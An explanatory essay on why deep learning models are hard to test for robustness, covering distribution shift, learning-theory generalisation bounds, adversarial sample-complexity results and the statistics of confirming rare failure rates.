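# Why deep learning models are hard to test for robustness

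## Learned models and the inputs nobody has checked

In deep learning, developers build software by fitting a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples instead of writing rules for it to follow. Engineers use the resulting models to read handwriting, label medical images, steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language. A model is robust if it still behaves as required when inputs are unusual, or when someone alters or chooses them to make it fail. Robustness is hard to establish because developers can check only a tiny share of the inputs a model could receive, and can predict only to a limited extent from those checks how it will behave on the rest.

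### From written rules to fitted models

In a conventional program, a person writes the steps. A program that sets ticket prices might contain a line that halves the price for anyone under 18, and someone reading the code can work out what a 17-year-old will pay without running it. Nobody has managed to write comparable rules for spotting a cat in a photograph. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), a training document from an international body that certifies software testers, describes an alternative in which developers supply cat images and the system extracts patterns from them that it later applies to new images.

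A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and an adjustable constant, and passes the sum through a fixed formula. Training begins with small random weights. A training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the examples, the network usually produces the right answer, but the developers have only a long list of numbers, none of which represents a fact such as "cats have whiskers". A feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to detect and use. For the most part, the developers neither choose the features nor know what they are.

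### A classifier for handwritten digits

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1994, is a convenient running example. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels, and a classifier has to name the digit. Developers train a model on 60,000 of the images and measure its error on a separate test set of 10,000. The test images have to be separate because a flexible model, one that can represent a very wide range of functions, can score perfectly on its training examples by memorising them. Generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data.

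By this measure, digit recognition works well. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) trained a small network of 1990s design that misread 0.82% of the usual MNIST test set. They also reconstructed 50,000 test digits that MNIST's creators had prepared but never distributed, and the network misread 1.08% of those. The rise is small, and the margins of sampling error just overlap. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the best models now get all but a few pathological test images right.

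These figures depend on whose handwriting is in the test set. MNIST's digits came from US Census Bureau employees and from high school students, whose writing was harder to read. The original release used the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. In a 1992 competition on that release, systems that misread under 1% of held-out digits from the employees misread roughly 10% of the students'. A distribution describes how likely each input is in a given setting, and a difference between the inputs met in use and those used in training or testing is called a distribution shift. Untidy writing accounts for some of the gap, but people misread only about 1.5% of the same digits. MNIST's creators removed the shift by mixing both groups into both sets. An error of 0.82% therefore describes digits from these writers, cropped and centred in one particular way, and does not estimate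 the error on cheques that customers photograph in poor light.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define robustness relative to a stated domain of input changes and a permitted loss of performance. A digit classifier might count as robust to tilting if rotating the images by up to 15 degrees lowers its accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The permitted loss depends on the use, and should be much smaller for a system that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter. Ben Braiek and Khomh also consider good generalisation to familiar data necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

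### Examples as a partial specification

In an interview published as *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli, who then led DeepMind's research on safe and robust AI, gave a reason why success on one set of examples leaves so much open. Programmers used to tell a computer how to do a task, but with training they tell it what to do, by listing inputs and the outputs they want. In Kohli's terms, the list is only a partial specification. A full one would state what the model must do over a whole range of inputs.

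Sixty thousand labelled digits give the right answers for only those sixty thousand images. Countless functions match all of those labels but disagree on other inputs, and the labels alone provide no reason to prefer one function over another. Which one a method learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some of the functions that fit its data over others. Kohli acknowledged that researchers had studied this since the beginning of machine learning, and theorists have proved limits on the error of some learned models. But he thought systems had become more complex, making it much harder to analyse how any particular one will generalise.

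Kohli argued that a few well-chosen questions are a poor guide to how a neural network will behave on unchecked inputs, even though employers can learn a lot about job applicants this way. A short interview works, he said, because the interviewer is also human and knows enough about how people think to infer the rest from a few answers. That inference is less reliable for a bird, and the interviewer has little basis for it with a neural network. Kohli pointed to image classifiers that perform very well on a standard test but label a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture.

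*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes much the same argument. For a concept such as the haiku, let X be the set of all relevant texts. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each text in X as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, H. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A good exam therefore needs only a small set of questions S, chosen so that any f in H that agrees with f* on all of S must equal f*. This guarantee covers only interpretations in H, so a language model whose possible misunderstandings lie outside H can answer every question in S correctly and still have the concept wrong.

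To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example of it, and 40% of the time at editing one. Those models are now old, so the rates should not be read as a measure of current ones. The assumption that a person who can define a concept can use it is also open to doubt. But whatever the rates, an exam designed around human mistakes is a sound test of a model only if the model makes the same kinds of mistakes as humans, and that has to be shown separately.

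### How many inputs are there?

The input space is the set of every input a model could be given. If each of the 784 pixels in a 28 by 28 image can be only black or white, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. A test set of 10,000 images covers roughly one in 10^232 of them. MNIST images are the same size, but each pixel can be any of 256 shades of grey, which raises the total to about 10^1888.

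We can conclude very little from the number of possible images alone. Almost all of them are noise, like the static on an untuned television, and nobody cares how a classifier labels them. Many ordinary programs also have large input spaces. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and engineers trust such programs without trying every pair.

The meaningful inputs are a much smaller set, but still an enormous one. There are about 2 × 10^22 ways to flip exactly ten pixels in a single clear image of a 4, and a person would read nearly all of the results as a 4 with some specks on it. More importantly, nobody can write down exactly which images belong to the set. A 4 whose top closes gradually turns into a 9, and readers will disagree about some of the shapes in between. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* mentions an older collection of postal digits in which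 a noticeable share of the images look unrecognisable to people. Without a rule for what belongs to the set, a tester cannot draw a fair sample from it or say how much of it a test has covered. Collecting more images helps with the kinds of handwriting that someone thought to collect.

Training examples are few relative to the possible inputs, even for language models, which developers train on trillions of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different sequences of 20 words. Most of these are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber anything in the training data. Testers of language models face what ISTQB calls the "input explosion problem", because the output depends on the user's request, any standing instructions from the developer, the earlier conversation and settings such as the one that controls randomness.

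### Average error, shifted inputs and the worst case

People who ask whether a model "works" may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that helps answer one can be nearly useless for the others.

- **Average error on familiar inputs.** How often is the model wrong on inputs from the same distribution as its training data?
- **Behaviour under distribution shift.** How often is it wrong once the inputs come from a different distribution, such as new writers or a new camera?
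- **Worst-case behaviour.** Is there any input within a stated range on which it breaks its specification?

The first two concern a failure rate, the probability that a model breaks its specification on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The worst case depends only on whether any input makes the model break its specification, however unlikely that input is.

A digit classifier might misread every 7 that has a bar through the stem, as many Europeans write it, but read every other digit correctly. If barred sevens make up one in a thousand digits in the country where it is tested, it scores 99.9%. In a country where nearly everyone bars their sevens, it would misread almost 10% of digits, assuming a tenth of all digits are sevens. The classifier fails the requirement to read every legible 7 in both countries.

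Models are usually trained on one set of data and tested on another, which measures their average error on familiar inputs. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, and they want models to perform acceptably even in the worst case. How much this matters depends on the use. A post office can tolerate an occasional misread digit if a person catches the letter later. Where a single mistake may have large consequences, as Kohli and colleagues note of some autonomous systems, even a very small failure probability is unacceptable. However, some worst-case inputs are so contrived that they will only occur if an attacker builds them, and an operator with no attackers may reasonably give them less weight.

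### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Conventional software also has far more inputs than anyone can try. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024) describes a standard way of choosing which to test, called equivalence partitioning. The tester divides the inputs into classes whose members the program should process in the same way. If one member of a class exposes a defect, any other member should expose it too, so one test per class is enough. If the ticket program lets in children under 5 for free and charges half price from 5 to 17, there are three classes of valid age, and three tests cover them. Careful testers also test the ages on either side of each boundary, because programmers often put boundaries in the wrong place.

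Testers can also check their tests against the code by counting how many of its branches, the points where a program goes one way or another, the tests have exercised. An untested branch shows them where to look next. ISTQB warns that working out how a program will treat different values is often complicated, and that exercising a branch will not reveal every defect in it. But the classes correspond to something a tester can find in the requirements or the code.

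A trained network has no such visible classes. It puts every image through the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single test image can exercise practically every line of the program that runs it. Only the numbers differ from one image to the next, and ISTQB notes that networks "do not follow explicitly coded paths". Testers can still sort images from the outside, by digit or by thickness of stroke, which helps them find groups on which a model does badly. But these are human categories, and the network may not treat two thin-stroked sevens alike, so a pass on one is only weak evidence about the other. For example, a person would see a school bus both before and after the change that made a network label the image an ostrich.

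In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Kohli argued that ordinary software and machine learning share the same underlying problem, although the complexity takes a different form. He recalled that Windows computers used to crash routinely, and that decades of work on testing and formal analysis had made such failures rare. He also said that networks have simpler and more uniform building blocks than typical programs, which makes it easier to calculate how a whole range of inputs will pass through them at once. The harder part, in his view, is deciding what to check, since "you can only verify what you can specify". A ticket price can be specified in a sentence, but developers still use sixty thousand examples in place of a specification for a legible 7.

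## Learning theory: why flexible models generalise and what the guarantees cover

Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a model's training examples imply about its behaviour on other inputs. Its central difficulty appears even in a task with eight inputs. Each input is three bits, and the correct label is 0 or 1. A learning method sees five labelled examples: 000 has label 0, 001 has label 1, 010 has label 1, 011 has label 0 and 100 has label 1. Each of the other three inputs could have either label, so eight different functions fit all five examples. Here are three of them.

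| Rule for giving label 1 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one bit is 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An odd number of bits are 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first bit is 1, or the last two bits differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules are simple, and the examples give no reason to prefer one over the others. A tester who checks 101 and 110 still cannot tell "exactly one" from "an odd number", because those rules differ only on 111. Researchers have measured the same underspecification in trained networks.

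### No free lunch

Suppose a method chooses the odd-number rule, and all eight functions are equally likely to be the true one. One of the eight agrees with the rule on all three unseen inputs, three agree on two, three agree on one, and one agrees on none, so the method gets half of the unseen inputs wrong on average. Choosing any other function would give the same counts. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a similar example in which an algorithm predicts one of two outcomes on each of three days. All 128 possible algorithms have the same spread of errors over the eight possible histories.

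No learning method beats random guessing on inputs outside its training data when performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. David Wolpert published general versions of this result in the 1990s. If the true function is picked at random from all possible functions, the label of an unseen input is equally likely to be either of two values, regardless of the labels already seen, so any prediction is wrong half the time. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives a consequence for single tasks. For any method whose training set covers at most half the inputs, there is a task that some function solves perfectly but on which the method has at least a one in ten chance of an error rate of 10% or more.

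This pessimistic result does not carry over to real data because it gives equal weight to every function, an assumption that *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) identifies as crucial to the argument. Almost all functions have no pattern. Of all the ways to label a million images 0 or 1, fewer than one in 10^29 can be described in even 100 fewer bits than the list of labels itself. If real labels were like this, knowing that one image shows a 4 would not help to label a slightly thicker copy of it. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a method that favours short descriptions and, given some further assumptions, performs well on all problems with compressible structure.

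A bias helps only where it matches the task. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes this match as how well an algorithm is "aligned" with the real world. Simple rules may work well for handwriting in general, even if the particular simple rule that a network has learned for sevens with a bar through the stem does not.

### Networks that fit random labels

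Before 2016, a common explanation for good test scores was that models were not flexible enough to memorise their training data. Most sets of a thousand points do not lie near any straight line, so if a line passes close to all of them, the fit is probably not a coincidence. Classical learning theory makes this argument precise using capacity, a measure of how freely a class of models can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is finite, with enough independent examples the training error of every model in the class is close to its true error, whatever distribution the examples come from.

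*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) showed that an inability to fit arbitrary labels cannot explain why neural networks generalise. The experiments replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test set. Adding two common safeguards against memorisation, random cropping and a penalty on large weights, raised the test score only to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

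Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, 120,784 weights are enough, which is a tiny network by modern standards. For a class of models this flexible, the classical bound allows an error of 100%.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn explain that a guarantee that holds under every distribution requires a model class with finite capacity. A model from a more flexible class can still do well on the distributions it meets in practice, but its success needs another explanation.

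### Benign overfitting and inductive bias

A model is overparameterised if it has more parameters (adjustable weights) than training examples. The CIFAR-10 network had about 33 parameters for each training image. Benign overfitting occurs when such a model fits its training data perfectly, including any wrong labels, and still predicts well on new inputs.

Curve fitting shows how this can happen. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, fitted polynomials to noisy samples of a smooth function. As they added terms, the test error fell, rose to a peak when there were as many terms as samples, and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent. Past the peak, many curves pass through every sample. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, reaches the one with the smallest coefficients if it starts from zero. Given how Lavie and colleagues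 wrote their polynomials, that curve consists mainly of low-degree terms, with small high-degree terms that absorb the noise. The inductive bias therefore comes partly from the algorithm and partly from how the model represents functions.

Overfitting can also do harm. Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign cases from "tempered" ones, in which the model is roughly right everywhere but fitting the noise has made it noticeably worse, and "catastrophic" ones, in which its predictions are useless. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomised.

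Even when overfitting is benign, a network can have faults that barely affect its average error. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an analysis that splits the fitted function into a simple part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which passes through the noisy examples. Few new inputs land on a spike, so the average error stays low. But a network that has perfectly fitted a 4 mislabelled as a 9 will classify that image, and perhaps some close copies, as a 9. Someone searching for failures could find them at these spikes.

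The source of a large network's bias is less clear. Many researchers have looked to the training algorithm, which does have some effect. In small experiments, *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) found a gap of 1.61 percentage points in generalisation between training with small and large batches of examples. But *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proved that a network can generalise without any help from the algorithm. It considered a network of width W and depth D whose weights are chosen at random from all those that fit the training data. If a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, could also fit the data, the large network's error shrinks roughly in proportion to wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples. This is because a large network can reproduce a small one in an enormous number of ways, which far outnumber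 the settings that fit the data but generalise badly.

The theorem requires the small network to match the true function closely on every input that can occur, and nobody has shown that such a network exists for photographs or language. Madhow and Wang also allow for wrong labels, but when these make up a fixed share of the data, their bound is on the order of W times that share. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1% of labels wrong, the bound exceeds 100%.

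### A guarantee from description length

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the strongest case that theory already accounts for all this. Wilson points out that much older kinds of model also fit noise without losing the ability to generalise. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It follows simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise. On this view, good generalisation takes a flexible model and a soft preference for simple solutions. There has also long been a suitable guarantee, which depends on how briefly one can describe the model that training found, and not on how many other models it might have found:

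error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

- The error on the left is the probability that the model is wrong on a new input from the training distribution.
- The training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong.
- K is the length of the model's description in bits, in a code that somebody fixed before seeing the data.
- n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from one distribution.
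- δ is the probability that an unlucky sample makes the guarantee false.

The proof begins with a single model chosen before anyone sees the data. Its training error is then an ordinary average over the n training examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, the probability that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²).

But training picks the model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to hold for every model at once. We can do this by dividing the permitted failure probability δ among the models, giving a model with a K-bit description the share δ × 2^(−K). If no description is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ × 2^(−K) and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. The chance that at least one model exceeds its limit is at most the sum of the shares, so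 with probability at least 1 − δ the guarantee holds for whichever model training picks.

For a model with a description of K = 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes), trained on n = 1,000,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, K ln 2 is about 69,315 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Dividing their sum by 2,000,000 gives 0.0347, and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.19. A model that misclassifies 1% of its training examples therefore has a true error of at most about 20%. Raising the confidence by reducing δ to one in a million leaves the margin at about 0.19, but narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take about 350 million examples.

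The size of the margin depends mainly on how far the network can be compressed. A million weights stored at 32 bits each would make K 32 million and the margin about 3.3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. But many trained networks compress well. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters, at 95% confidence, and similar methods give meaningful bounds for language models with billions. The formula also distinguishes real labels from random ones. A description of a network that has memorised random labels in ten classes must in effect contain those labels, at about 3.3 bits each. The margin is then at least 1.07 however many examples there are, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

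### Does the bound explain why networks generalise?

Sterkenburg and colleagues think accounts like Wilson's leave a gap. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the capacity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of individual models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting that simplicity to generalisation. They accept that description-length bounds can give useful numbers, but such a bound is tight only if the models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. In their view, calling the preference for such models "Occam's razor" makes this assumption look like a general principle of good method.

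They also object that simplicity depends on the code, because a model with a short description in one code may have a long one in another. Wilson answers that switching between general-purpose programming languages adds at most the length of a translator to the description, typically no more than kilobytes. That is negligible compared with terabytes of training data, but not always compared with the model. In the example above, a ten-kilobyte translator would raise the margin from 0.19 to 0.25.

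A developer who has trained a model can compress it, measure K and use the bound without assuming that the world is simple. But the proof does not explain why training on real data so often produces a model that compresses well. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. Lavie and colleagues report a "substantial gap" between theory and practice, since networks often generalise even when they violate the conditions of the available proofs.

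### What the guarantee leaves out

The description-length bound covers average error on new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, which must be independent. A million video frames from one car journey provide far less evidence than a million independent pictures. For a finished model, an ordinary test set usually gives a much tighter estimate of the same average, though it is also limited when failures are rare.

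The bound gives no information about which inputs fail, and it cannot rule out a disastrous answer to any particular one. It also does not apply once the distribution changes. A correct bound for the digits written by Census Bureau employees, for example, would not have covered the digits written by the students.

However, the proof allows a stricter definition of error, which counts a digit as wrong if any change to it within a stated range makes the model misread it. The same steps would bound how often that happens on new digits. To use this bound, developers would need to know the strict training error, and they could count a training image as correct only after ruling out a misreading under every permitted change. The strict training error may also be much harder to keep low, and two theorems concern this added difficulty.

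### The price in examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy with the number needed to withstand an attacker. In their main model, each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The inputs follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, centred on θ for one class and −θ for the other. Each coordinate of θ is about 1 in size, but the spread of inputs in each coordinate can be as large as about d^(1/4), so any single coordinate is weak evidence of the class.

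One training example is enough for ordinary accuracy. A classifier can store it and check whether a new input points in roughly the same direction or the opposite one. With high probability, this classifier is wrong on at most 1% of new inputs, because the d weak clues together give strong evidence of the class.

The stored example is mostly noise, with coordinates of size about d^(1/4). An attacker who can change each coordinate of a new input by up to ε can shift them all against the stored example. The combined effect is about ε × d × d^(1/4), while the real signal is only about d, so the attack succeeds once ε is larger than roughly d^(−1/4).

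Averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough to reduce the error under attack to 1%. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learning method is wrong nearly half the time under attack, regardless of computing power. For a fixed ε, robustness therefore requires about √d times as many examples, which is 28 times as many for an image of 784 pixels, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants.

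The result depends heavily on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A classifier can round each coordinate to the nearer value, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough, even under attack. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and adding a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of images a network needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where a network trained to resist attacks classified attacked training images almost perfectly but got only 47% of attacked test images right, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

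These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but the theorem covers only two idealised clusters of points and small changes to each coordinate. It does not give the amount of data needed for photographs or text. The extra examples need not all be labelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and answers that change under attack. Measuring the second part does not require labels, and adding unlabelled images improved robustness on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

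### The price in parameters

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) studied how large a model must be to fit its data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If L is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much. Fitting n examples takes roughly n parameters, but they proved that fitting them smoothly takes roughly n × d, where d is the number of dimensions of each input. More generally, a model with p parameters that fits the data must have an L of at least about √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for the noise. With p = n and d = 784, this lower bound is 28.

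The theorem has three assumptions. The parameters must be of moderate size, and small changes to them must have limited effects on the output. The labels must contain unpredictable noise, and the model must fit the training data more closely than an ideal predictor could, given that noise. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means any smooth function of a random input takes nearly the same value almost every time. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.

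The proof relies on isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions are nearly constant on random inputs. A smooth function fixed in advance can therefore match n randomly varying labels only by luck, with a probability of about e^(−nd/L²). A class of models with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. Adding up their probabilities, much as in the description-length proof, shows that probably none of them fits the labels unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

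Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real networks but called the comparison "highly speculative". MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. If their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, then under the law a robust network needs 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In earlier experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, while the networks people were then training for robustness had at most 10^9.

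Later work shows that the law depends on its isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption, and for arbitrary bounded inputs the factor d disappears from the law. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, recovers the original law under a weaker assumption about the inputs, but only while the number of parameters is not too large compared with the number of examples. Above that limit, the proven requirement for a smooth fit falls from about n × d parameters to about n × √d, and for some distributions no stronger general law is possible.

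Having enough parameters does not make a model robust, either. Peter cites work on one simple type of network that stays sensitive to small changes at any size. The theorem also does not apply if a developer stops training before the model fits the noise. Many large language models fall outside it for a similar reason. Fitting below the noise level takes at least roughly as many parameters as training examples, and these models often have fewer, so the theorem sets no minimum size for them.

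## Statistics: what a finite number of tests shows about rare failures

Testers can estimate a finished model's failure rate without a theory of how training produced the model. They draw inputs from the distribution they care about, run the model on them and count the failures. This black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs and works the same way for a model of any size. It becomes difficult when failures are so rare that the tests find none.

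### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each input, independently of the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all of n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. After a clean run, we can rule out at 95% confidence every value of p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is

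p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a model that people use a billion times a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A model that passes 2,000 tests may never fail, or it may fail 1.5 million times a day, and the tests cannot distinguish between these cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a safety evaluation of an OpenAI model that found no instances of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs. That result puts the upper limit on the rate of this misconduct at about 0.11%.

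Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures goes from about 3/n to 4.6/n. A single failure in n tests raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, so one failure in 2,000 tests gives a limit of 0.24%.

The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above 0.15% would pass all 2,000 tests less than one time in twenty. The probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.15% also depends on what we knew about the model beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

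The formula does not include the size of the input space. Ten thousand random digits give the same limit whether there are 10^236 possible images or 10^1888, just as a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. An enormous input space therefore does not make an average harder to estimate. Whether the tests are sufficient depends on how low the failure rate has to be and on whether they meet the rule's conditions.

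### When the limit is too optimistic

The upper limit on the failure rate is valid only if the tests are independent. Suppose a tester writes 20 questions and rewords each one 100 times. If the model either passes or fails all the rewordings of a question, the 2,000 tests give only as much information as 20 independent tests, and the upper limit is 14% instead of 0.15%.

The upper limit on the failure rate also depends on how reliably a person or program recognises failures. If this judge misses half of them, the true limit is twice as high. The judge needs only the right label to recognise a misread digit, but a subtle error in a long piece of legal advice is much harder to spot.

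The limit also applies only to the distribution that the test inputs came from and the model that the testers ran. If developers retrain the model to fix a failure, the earlier failure-free results don't apply to the new model. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be another long run without failures.

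### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before deep learning. For some aircraft systems, the requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per 10^9 hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that meeting this requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure to confirm that a system meets the requirement, or about 340,000 years if they tested a single copy.

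*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a slightly stricter case, a system with a one in 10^9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies, and that one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

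They also considered two ways to avoid such long tests. The first is to track how quickly a program's failure probability per input falls as programmers remove its bugs, and to extrapolate. In one experiment, it fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

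Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. However, when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot easily establish independence either. In Butler and Finelli's example, the versions fail together once in ten million hours, and a century of testing would probably miss such a failure.

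These waiting times depend on how fast a system can be tested. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and takes about as long to process them in a test as in flight. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days instead of over a million years. Models that answer separate requests are closer to this favourable case, because developers can run many copies in parallel. Developers may be able to generate a million answers but not to judge them all reliably.

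Self-driving cars are harder to test this way, at least on real roads. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate shows that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, so a company could hardly finish the test before putting its cars into service. If the company changed the driving software partway through, the earlier miles might also no longer count.

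### What prior evidence can add

Nobody starts from complete ignorance, and we might hope that other evidence could replace most of the testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined this with a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it using the test results. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that a system will run for at least another t hours is

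((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe the prior belief. For an observer who begins with a particular form of ignorance, this reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. So after 1,000 clean hours, the observer should think it equally likely that the next failure will come within another 1,000 hours or after them. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion clean hours of testing.

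The same formula shows how strong a prior belief must be to support a claim of very high reliability. If a = 1, the median time to the next failure is b + t₀, so b acts like a number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the system before the test begins. To claim a median of a million hours after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours, the observer has to start with a credit of 999,000 hours, and the test contributes only 0.1% of the total. Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from their own example, and insist that a belief this strong needs a scientific basis.

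The record of earlier products built in the same way is one possible basis for predicting whether a new one will meet its target. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Developers who train a new model on new data also have to judge how similar it is to their earlier models.

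Mathematical proofs could also give confidence in a system's reliability, but they apply to a formal description of the system, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining a good development record with a long test without failures. The combination gives more confidence than either alone, but in their view not dramatically more.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, later judged that this message still held. They explained that the lowest failure probability a test can support depends on the system and the evidence available, and is not a fixed figure such as 10^−4 or 10^−5, a common misreading of their earlier paper. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the simulation and the method of judging outputs were trustworthy. They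 also suggested that good engineering practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that its failure rate is below a particular number, but this is little help with a digit classifier that is known to misread some digits.

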